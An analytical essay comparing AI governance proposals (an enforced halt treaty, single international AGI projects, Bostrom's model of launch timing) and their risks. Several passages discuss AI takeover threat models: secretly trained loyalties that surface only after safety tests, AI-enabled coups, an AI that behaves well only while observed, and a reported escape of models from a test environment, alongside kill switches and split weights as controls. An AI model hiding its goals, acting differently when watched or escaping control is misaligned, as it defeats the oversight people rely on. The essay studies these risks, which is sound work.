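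Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions and visa bans. If there were credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. A member would have to publish its reasons, limit the harm to civilians "wherever practical", and stop when the threat had gone. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025.

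Before leaving the treaty, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. Other members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues justify force as self-defence, because a misaligned superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Self-defence gives force a better claim to legitimacy than good consequences alone, since countries do not usually need an attacker's consent to defend themselves. But the draft treaty presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption would cover a country that repeated DeepSeek-V3's training run, although the original run harmed nobody on the scale the treaty is meant to prevent. The self-defence argument is much stronger against a project close to superintelligence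 than against one that has only crossed a cautious threshold.

The Executive Council would review each use of force afterwards, but its decisions must be unanimous, so the United States and China could each block condemnation of their own attacks. Strikes on a nuclear-armed country might also start a war, and the enforcement cost *E* should include that risk.

The research ban raises a different legitimacy problem because it would restrict what people may teach and publish. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. A case against a magazine might have settled whether this is constitutional, but the government dropped it in 1979. AI research also has far more civilian uses than bomb design. Nobody knows exactly which ideas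 lead to superintelligence, so the technical body would need broad discretion to decide what to restrict. Its head could widen the restrictions immediately for thirty days if delay posed a security risk.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but they expect the current course to be worse. They argue that if one company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. That is a serious danger, but a treaty run by two governments would reduce it partly by giving those governments more power. Scher and colleagues also suggest limits on each agency's authority and more openness, which would help most in countries where courts and voters can enforce them.

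### How the halt would end

MIRI's treaty would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, without renouncing it. Bostrom has observed that Yudkowsky and Soares also favour building it after a very long delay. This fits their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose central claim is about superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". They disagree with the AI companies much more about how long to wait and what to learn first than about whether superintelligence could ever be worth having.

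Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits. Alignment researchers should have had years of success and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project for further development. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment or concentrated power. The 2025 public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence would also require strong public support before the ban is lifted.

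It is hard to turn such conditions into a test. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. They mainly explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. He then rated possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training, including how accurately each would track the real danger and how easily countries could verify it:

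| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare to race as soon as it arrives |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Somebody causes an incident to keep the limit in place |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | A country whose membership is required holds out |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Governments disagree with the experts who judge it |
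| No condition at all | Medium | High | The limit continues after the danger has passed |

Progress on safety is the most accurate condition, but a safety test can be misleading. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting it to produce harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the private test had been the exit condition, the limit might have ended even though the system's defence could be broken.

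Finke therefore recommends leaving the condition open at first. A five-year agreement would set up a new organisation to propose conditions, which would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree by the deadline, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. He chose a short period so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up.

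Disagreement would end the restrictions on training under Finke's plan but keep them in place under MIRI's. Under Finke's, a country that wants to resume training can wait five years and then refuse both the conditions and the extension. MIRI's treaty has no end date, and permanently relaxing it requires the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep everyone under the limit, perhaps because it had fallen behind and expected to lose once training resumed.

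If misaligned superintelligence would permanently end human control, MIRI's default is safer, because a ban is easier to undo than a takeover. That reasoning assumes that the people who can lift the limit will do so when the danger has passed. Under MIRI's treaty, everyone outside the two leading countries would have to trust those countries to lift it. Finke mentions a compromise in which only a designated group of signatories would have to agree to move to the next phase. This could prevent a single country from blocking the move, but the signatories would first have to agree on who belonged to the group.

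## One international project for frontier AI

Anyone who wants a halt to end eventually has to decide who may train the next system. Some advocates would give all frontier training to a single international body and ban it everywhere else. Supporters hope such a body could keep developing AI without a race. Critics fear a body with the world's only powerful AI would be about as dangerous as the AI itself.

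### Two designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a body that would be the only lawful developer of advanced AI. (Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI company.) Member countries would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit MIRI's researchers later chose for their treaty. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would withhold advanced chips from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

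MAGIC would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. It would move on to more capable systems only if it succeeded, and then slowly. If it failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Its scientists would use computers cut off from the internet, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison if they leaked secrets.

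The project would first produce scientific results, such as medical discoveries made with narrow AI systems, and share them fairly among its members. Any country could join the ban on outside training, but only vetted experts could do the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the project's security in much more detail than its governance, and they give no voting rule. They also leave aside whether countries would agree to the plan.

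William MacAskill fills in much of the missing detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as tentative work in progress. He calls his design "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up and owned a global satellite communications system. He and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

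The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Shares would be divided as follows, and only countries' shares would carry votes:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
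| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that respect the limit on training | 10% |
| Other countries and companies that choose to invest | 23% |

The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders.

Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to show that the model could not do much to automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times MAGIC's and above the roughly 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations that Fithian's estimate implies for GPT-6 Astra, but the project could lower the limit. Countries outside the project that respected the limit would get some access to its models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their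 sovereignty. Other countries outside the project would lose all AI-related trade.

MAGIC would slow AI down from the start, whereas MacAskill's project would probably speed it up. He wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. He would accept getting AGI sooner because a project far ahead of its competitors could stop for a few months at the most dangerous moments without losing its lead. This is risky for someone who wants a pause, because the acceleration comes first and the project might never choose to stop.

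### The case for a monopoly

A single project would have no competitors to overtake it, so it could take as long as it needed to investigate a worrying test result. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, adds that such a project would give the world democratic oversight of a technology that corporations are now racing to develop.

Having fewer developers also means fewer chances for something to go wrong. If each of *n* developers independently has a chance *r* of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does so is

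1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

With *r* at 5%, the chance of at least one failure is 5% for one developer and about 23% for five. The difference would be smaller in practice, because developers who use similar methods would tend to make the same mistakes. A monopoly might also be more careless than the companies it replaced. But if one failure anywhere is enough for a catastrophe, the number of developers still matters.

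Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a more general argument for strong global authority. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and that physicists could not keep this secret for long. Governments might have to confiscate ordinary materials, raid homes and watch everyone continuously, and even then some cities would probably be destroyed. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that before physicists investigated.

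His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes;
- countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their security is at stake;
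- people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. The world would need far stronger policing and global governance to be able to prevent it in general. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he does not claim it settles whether such powers are desirable.

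If superintelligence is what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, his argument supports a ban on training outside the joint project more directly than it supports the project itself. A complete ban, with no joint project, would also keep superintelligence from being built. The project appeals mainly to people who want superintelligence eventually, or who expect a complete ban to break down. It also depends on superintelligence remaining hard to build. If better methods let small groups train it on a few chips, the project would need surveillance close to what Bostrom imagines for a world where nuclear bombs are easy to make.

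Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and pointed to the downsides of relying too much on governance. Bostrom's definitions allow for that concern. He counts institutional designs as technologies, so a world authority that nobody could remove might itself be a black ball.

A monopoly also has to include the main rivals to end the race. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western project with several and finds it unclear whether centralising would lengthen the American lead. Pooling chips would speed up the work, but bureaucracy and a lack of competing ideas would slow it. China would probably respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the models. The race between Western companies might not be so bad, since governments could regulate it and companies could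 compete to look safer or to expose flaws in each other's systems.

The note concludes that one Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls the question very uncertain. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, partly because the other governments could restrain the United States. His design still leaves China with little influence, so it might intensify the race with China. MAGIC could avoid that if the United States and China founded it together, but that would be much harder to negotiate. Adding partners would also let more people leak or steal the technology. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought this problem alone might make a multilateral project undesirable.

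### How a monopoly could lead to a coup

Carlsmith worries that international restraint tends to concentrate power even when that is nobody's aim. With a single project, concentration is the plan. Most coups have needed help from many people, and soldiers or officials can refuse to give it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy. Applied to a single project, the danger would develop roughly like this:

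1. A few people control the most capable AI, and nobody else has anything comparable.
2. AI systems take over the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, so leaders need the cooperation of fewer people.
3. The leaders make these systems loyal to themselves. They might simply order the systems to obey them, or secretly train in a loyalty that shows only after the systems have passed their safety tests.
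4. They use AI to plan, hack, persuade people and design weapons until no court, army or rival can stop them.
5. They seize power, and the AI systems keep them in it.

A legal monopoly completes step 1 before anyone has done anything wrong. Forethought's 2024 note explains how the monopoly would also make the later steps easier. Fewer outside experts would have the skills to find a secret loyalty, and no competitor would pressure the project to sell its best systems to the public. The project would probably also work very closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

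A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a human coup could help a misaligned AI take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, and could hardly use other people to control the AI at the same time. If so, concentrated power is an enforcement cost *E* and also raises *q*, the risk of losing control to AI despite the restraint.

Sharing control among governments should make a coup less likely. If each of the nine founders independently had a 10% chance of turning authoritarian, the chance of six or more doing so would be about 1 in 16,000, so requiring six to agree would offer a lot of protection. The actual protection would be weaker, because authoritarian movements often spread between countries and one founder would have most of the votes and half the computers.

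This danger has to be weighed against the one the project reduces. Suppose the project lowers the risk of an AI takeover by three percentage points but makes a permanent dictatorship five points more likely. The project would then do more harm than good if a dictatorship destroyed over 60% of the future's value. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, and people disagree about how much value a dictatorship would destroy.

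Some critics would rather spread power widely than try to make a monopoly safe. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, warned the same year that restricting powerful models to a few organisations would give those organisations dangerous power over everyone else. Their approach suits threats that people can defend against, such as many cyberattacks. It is much weaker against an AI that nobody can control, and in Bostrom's example of an easy nuclear bomb, giving everyone access would be fatal.

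### One project's values

People who dislike how one company's AI behaves can currently use another's. If a single international project built all frontier AI, they would have to persuade whoever runs it to change the AI's behavior, so everyone would have a stake in which values the project aims to give its AI.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, goes further, arguing that the project's board could in effect become a world government. Whoever builds the first AGI has to write its model specification, the rules for how it should behave. The board would probably have the last word when those rules were unclear or somebody wanted to change them. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries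 and stop anyone from building a rival system. The board's rules for an AI product could then affect how everyone lives. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that this will happen, because nobody knows how fast or concentrated the progress would be.

MacAskill's draft treaty already sets a value target by defining beneficial AGI partly as AGI that protects individual rights and helps people live "longer, happier and more flourishing lives". Many people would support that, but a one-party state might object to protecting individual rights, and some monks might not want longer lives. The treaty's members would also have to agree on what flourishing is before they could train a system to promote it.

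Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would at least count everyone alive equally. MacAskill's plan gives a majority of the voting shares to the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. The nine founding countries together have roughly 9% of the world's people. If every country respected the limit on training, India would get a little under 1% of the shares free and would have to buy any more. MacAskill admits that the group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but he thinks the United States would refuse anything much more equal.

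MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that worldwide representation might do little to improve the future. Replacing one ruler with a coalition that represents a hundred million people increases the number of people represented by a factor of 10⁸, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader. Only 31% did in the countries most likely to join a project, so including everyone might make authoritarian rule more likely.

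The first argument, about the variety of values the project would take into account, does little to show that the project has a right to rule the other 91% of humanity. They could admit that nine governments are much better than one dictator and still object that they never agreed to either.

### Whether the safeguards would hold

In a 2024 note, Forethought asked what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become very powerful. The safeguards in MacAskill's design are a good test case, because he tries to restrain the project's strongest member as well as outsiders.

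MacAskill's voting rule may restrain the United States less than it seems to. Companies' shares carry no votes. If the project counted only voting shares, and companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78 votes, exactly two-thirds. It could then make major decisions alone, unless six founders also had to agree. MacAskill's main proposal includes that requirement, but his draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote. Any real treaty based on his design would need to include the six-founder rule.

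MacAskill adds physical controls because even a well-written voting rule works only while the members obey it. The project would put half of its computing power outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part, so at least six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

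These controls would make a sudden takeover harder, but they have gaps. Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than one in use, because a model normally has to be decrypted to run. A government that seized a data centre while the model was running might be able to copy the model, unless special hardware prevented this. A kill switch would not stop a copy running elsewhere, and it would not work if the host country had disconnected it. Governments might also hesitate to use it once their hospitals and power grids depended on the AI.

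The chip-making founders could also refuse to supply the project. That threat is serious while the project needs their machines, but a refusal would take effect slowly, and a project that could automate its own chip industry would eventually stop needing them.

A growing lead weakens all of these threats. Suppose, for example, that the project's leaders value shared control at 60, sole control at 100 and a failed coup at 0, and that the other members have a chance *k* of stopping a coup. Attempting one is worth 100 × (1 − *k*) to the leaders, so they have a reason to keep sharing power only if *k* is above 40%. It may be well above that at first, but it falls as the lead grows, and below 40% the other members have to rely on the leaders' goodwill. The members would therefore need to notice the change and act before *k* falls to 40%, which they could do only if their own inspectors had full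 access to the project's most capable systems.

International membership may even weaken outside checks on the project. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that a government could take control of a private company that was becoming too powerful. A single country's project might still face threats from other countries that control parts of the chip supply. A coalition that included the whole supply chain would leave few outsiders able to resist it, so its members would have to restrain one another.

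MacAskill and Hadshar would also make the first arrangement temporary, as Intelsat's was, so that people could design a better one with AI's help. Under the draft treaty, members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. But if AGI led quickly to a decisive advantage, five years could be far too long. Intelsat's members could insist on renegotiating because no one could use its satellites to overpower them.

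Published rules for the AI's conduct might last longer than these outside controls. If the model specification forbade helping anyone to seize power, the AI could refuse illegal orders much as soldiers can, and its refusal would stay just as effective as the project's lead grew. MacAskill's ban on loyalty to a single country or person would partly do this. But the rule works only if alignment works and nobody secretly trains a version without it. Outsiders could check the AI's ordinary behaviour against the published rules, but this may not reveal a loyalty that appears only during a coup. Several independent teams would have to inspect the training itself.

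*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by a government, with shares open to buyers around the world and no new world body. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, foreign governments could invest too, and Bostrom considers the model robust because it relies on property rights that have already worked in practice. The model could also start sooner than an international project, which matters if AGI is close.

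Bostrom's proposal would share profits more reliably than control. A small shareholder gets dividends but cannot veto anything, and a foreign shareholder with a complaint would probably depend on the courts of the company's home country. Bostrom wants to reduce the risk that a government seizes the shares, but a government or company with a decisive lead could ignore the shareholders as easily as MacAskill's project could ignore its members. The version with several companies offers more protection, since one company's AI could help resist another's, but it brings back the race that a single project was supposed to end.

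## Bostrom's 2026 model of what delay costs people now alive

While governments negotiate a halt or set up a joint project, people will keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure. In his 2003 case for delay, Bostrom compared such losses with the whole future of humanity, which made them look small. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people who already exist. He finds that, on this person-affecting view, people would often do best to accept a substantial risk of catastrophe to get superintelligence fairly soon.

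About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

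### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, people can launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, Bostrom gives them an average of 40 more years, roughly the gap between a life expectancy at birth of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

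(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97%. The limit is much lower if superintelligence does less for medicine. If it raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to treat, the limit would be about 33%.

The general formula also allows for life getting better. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, so that life expectancy is 1/*m*₀ or 1/*m*₁. Let *w*₀ and *w*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once is better than never launching if

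*p* < 1 − (*w*₀ × *m*₁) / (*w*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case, and from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case.

These limits concern average life expectancy, which even a terrible gamble can raise. One reader of the paper pointed out that a 97% chance of killing everyone gives the same life expectancy as killing 97% of people for certain and letting the rest live 1,400 years. Hardly anybody would accept the second option, and the first is arguably worse, because it will probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable, only shown that life expectancy would rise. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to advance. His reply is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means that the 97% figure is little help in deciding what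 risk a government should accept.

### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that the risk at launch starts at *p*₀ and falls by a constant fraction *g* each year. After *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The average number of years that people now alive can expect is then

*Y*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

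The first part is the years they live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not help.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, a starting risk of 20% makes the bracket 1.07. Its logarithm, 0.071, divided by *r* gives a wait of 0.67 years, or about eight months. A starting risk of 50% makes the bracket 2.68 and the wait 9.4 years. Both waits match Bostrom's published figures.

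In both cases people launch when the risk has fallen to the same level, (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), which is 18.6%. At that point another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but deaths during the year would roughly cancel out that benefit. At lower levels of risk, the harm from those deaths would outweigh the benefit of waiting.

Bostrom's waiting times include these:

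| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because people would die waiting for an improvement that hardly comes. Very fast progress also favours a fairly early one, because a year or two of research removes nearly all the risk. The long waits lie in between, and only where the starting risk is high. (One published figure looks like a misprint. For a starting risk of 95% and a yearly fall of 1%, the paper has 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

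The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It uses a death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, but the actual rate is less than 0.8%. Most people now alive have a low death rate that will rise as they age, so far fewer of them would die during a delay of a few years than the model implies. The best launch date depends on the death rate around that date. With a starting risk of 20%, a death rate of 1% a year would lengthen the best wait from eight months to over eight and a half years and lower the risk at launch from 19% to 8%, if nothing else changed. Carlsmith, who used the actual death rate, needed a reduction in risk of at most one percentage point to justify another year's delay.

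The answer also depends on how much life superintelligence would add, but raising the assumed 1,400 years barely changes it. Although some readers thought that figure arbitrary and far too low, even people who could live for ever after the launch should wait until the risk fell to 19.2%, almost the same level as before. If they gained only 20 years, the wait from a starting risk of 20% would be nearly eleven years. A government that doubts superintelligence would soon cure ageing therefore has a reason to wait much longer, even if it cares only about its living citizens.

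### Discounting and the worse-off

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as this year. Many people care less about later years, so Bostrom applies a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 are worth about 18. The limit in the choice between now and never drops from 97% to about 44%. Discounting usually lengthens the wait too, because the centuries a successful launch might bring are worth less, while dying soon is still nearly as bad.

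A better life after the launch favors launching earlier. If it is good enough, discounting can even bring the launch forward, since impatient people want to start enjoying it. But with a 3% discount rate and risk falling 10% a year, nobody should launch at a risk above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards, because waiting improves the odds of reaching it.

Bostrom also allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would toss a coin for double their remaining years or immediate death. He therefore gives extra years diminishing value, so that doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. The waits below assume that risk falls by 10% a year, and each row adds to the one above it:

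| What the model includes | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Waiting benefits some people less than others. People who are old or ill may not live to see a later launch, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose if a launch fails. On a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, Bostrom concludes that superintelligence should come sooner. He argues that the younger populations of poor countries are not a reason for delay, because people there still tend to have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

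Bostrom considers what he calls the "full cup" objection, that someone who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Accepting it would favour the young and lengthen the wait considerably. He rejects it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might relieve. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's to prolong them.

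### A short pause just before release

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI is ready to deploy, because researchers cannot yet study the system itself. Once they have it, they can test it, alter it and use it to help with the research. He supposes that progress would then be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, slower for several years, and very slow indefinitely after that.

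A delay once the system exists could therefore be much more useful than the same delay earlier. Suppose that the risk is 20%, that it falls by 10% a year before the system exists, and that it falls by half in the first year afterwards. A year's delay before the system exists removes two percentage points of risk, while a year's pause just afterwards removes ten. About the same number of people would die during either delay. Bostrom sums up his strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his scenarios, the best pause after AGI becomes available is often a few months or a small number of years, and it can even be worth speeding up the earlier work to reach that stage sooner.

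In another version of the model, researchers test the system during the pause, launching sooner after good results and working longer after bad ones. They do not know whether its initial risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and consider each equally likely, which makes their average estimate 50%. They test the system each time their work reduces the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. If they ran one such test at the start, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20% and a fail would raise it to about 80%.

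This is more sensible than a pause with an arbitrary end date, but it assumes dangerous systems tend to fail their tests. An AI that behaved well only while researchers were watching could pass every time. The strategy also assumes developers can hold a finished system safely while they study it. Bostrom accepts that there may be no single moment of launch, and thinks the same reasoning should apply to a gradual release. It applies less well if the system can escape before anyone releases it, as the OpenAI models did from their test environment in July 2026. If a system could take over, the pause would have to come before the training run that creates it, when researchers would have less to study.

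A late pause also needs someone able to carry it out. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use up its own lead, because this requires no new enforcement body and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only months long. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Such a pause would resemble the treaty proposals for a halt, but it would be shorter and begin only when dangerous systems were close.

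Bostrom is warier of a government moratorium. It might exempt the armed forces, which would make AI development more secretive and more focused on weapons, and it could make a coup easier. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A worldwide ban would avoid some of these problems if it also covered military work, but it would be more likely to become permanent. He also raises familiar worries, such as an overhang.

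He also describes how leaders could keep extending a pause without anybody deciding to make it permanent. At each launch date, the people in charge might decide to wait a little longer. Even if nobody was inconsistent, each new group of leaders might be young and healthy enough to prefer another few decades. His formula would not cause this by itself, because if the death rate and the rate of progress stay the same, the risk at which people should launch is 18.6% whenever they do the calculation, and the remaining wait gets shorter each year. Whoever ran the pause would have to commit to a level of risk instead of a length of time, and would still need some way to measure that risk.

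### A cure for ageing without superintelligence

Delay does so much harm in the model because only launching the AI stops people from ageing. Bostrom accepts that another medical breakthrough could change this considerably. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might prefer to launch in 50 years' time. There would be five years of deaths at the present rate and 45 at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to less than ten years at the present rate. A credible prospect of the breakthrough would be enough to give people more time, even before it happened.

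Critics complained that the paper explores this possibility without estimating how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he counted this as another reason to pause late. His reply is partly persuasive, but it also suggests a way to reduce the deaths caused by a pause. A halt to frontier training could still let researchers use existing models for medicine, and MIRI's treaty would keep drug discovery legal. If such tools achieved even part of what superintelligence might, each year of delay would result in fewer deaths and the best launch date would be later.

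### What people want besides more years

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom doubts, in *Full speed ahead!*, that people want what the model maximises. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. Other critics point out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they can understand.

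In the paper, Bostrom expects the effects of people's concern for their families to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for the sake of parents who are closer to death. He told critics that AI might help people understand the world better than they do now. He also said that the desire for humanity to survive belonged in the impersonal analysis, which he had not written.

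But people now alive can care about humanity's survival without holding an impersonal theory, and a little of this concern changes the result. With a starting risk of 20%, falling 10% a year, the model's best plan is to wait eight months, which gives everyone an average of 1,121 more years. Waiting five years gives them about 1,094, a loss of 2.4%, but lowers the risk of extinction from 18.6% to 11.8%. Anyone who would accept that loss for that reduction in risk should prefer the longer wait. The eight-month wait is therefore best only for people who care almost entirely about how long those now alive will live.

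The model also leaves out futures that might be worse than death. Some readers feared that a few people would control an aligned AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, or would keep the new medicine for themselves. More safety research would not necessarily reduce that danger, as the case against a single project also suggests. Bostrom notes that the model could also err in the other direction, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If so, people could tolerate a higher risk of misalignment.

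### The missing impersonal view

In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to cover the impersonal view as well, but left it for future work that "might never get done". Haggstrom objects that this lets Bostrom argue for haste and then disown the conclusion by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chose to publish first.

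Another critic imagined earlier generations reasoning the same way. They could have risked the whole future for a slim chance of immortality for themselves, and there might be nobody alive today as a result.

In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is useful to study the parts separately. He also observed that governments usually act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible future people. Studying the parts separately is reasonable, and his 2003 paper already covered concern for possible future people.

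The presentation is harder to defend. The first sentence of the abstract compares superintelligence to surgery with no mention of whose interests count, and the person-affecting limit appears only in the second. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, which helped spread the paper, reproduced the abstract without discussing that limit. Bostrom states in the paper that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. A reader who wants to use it for policy has to decide how much weight to give future generations, and any weight favours a longer wait than the model gives, as long as waiting lowers the total risk of extinction.

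### Who may accept the risk

Readers disagreed about whether it is fair to say that delay kills, even if Bostrom is right about the benefits. Some argued that disease would cause the deaths, and that nobody blames a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure. Others replied that someone who forcibly stops a surgeon from operating does harm the patient. An enforced pause is closer to stopping the surgeon than to retiring. But developing the AI would be like operating on everyone at once, including people who had refused, and stopping an operation on unwilling patients is normally a duty.

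Haggstrom finds it shocking that the paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

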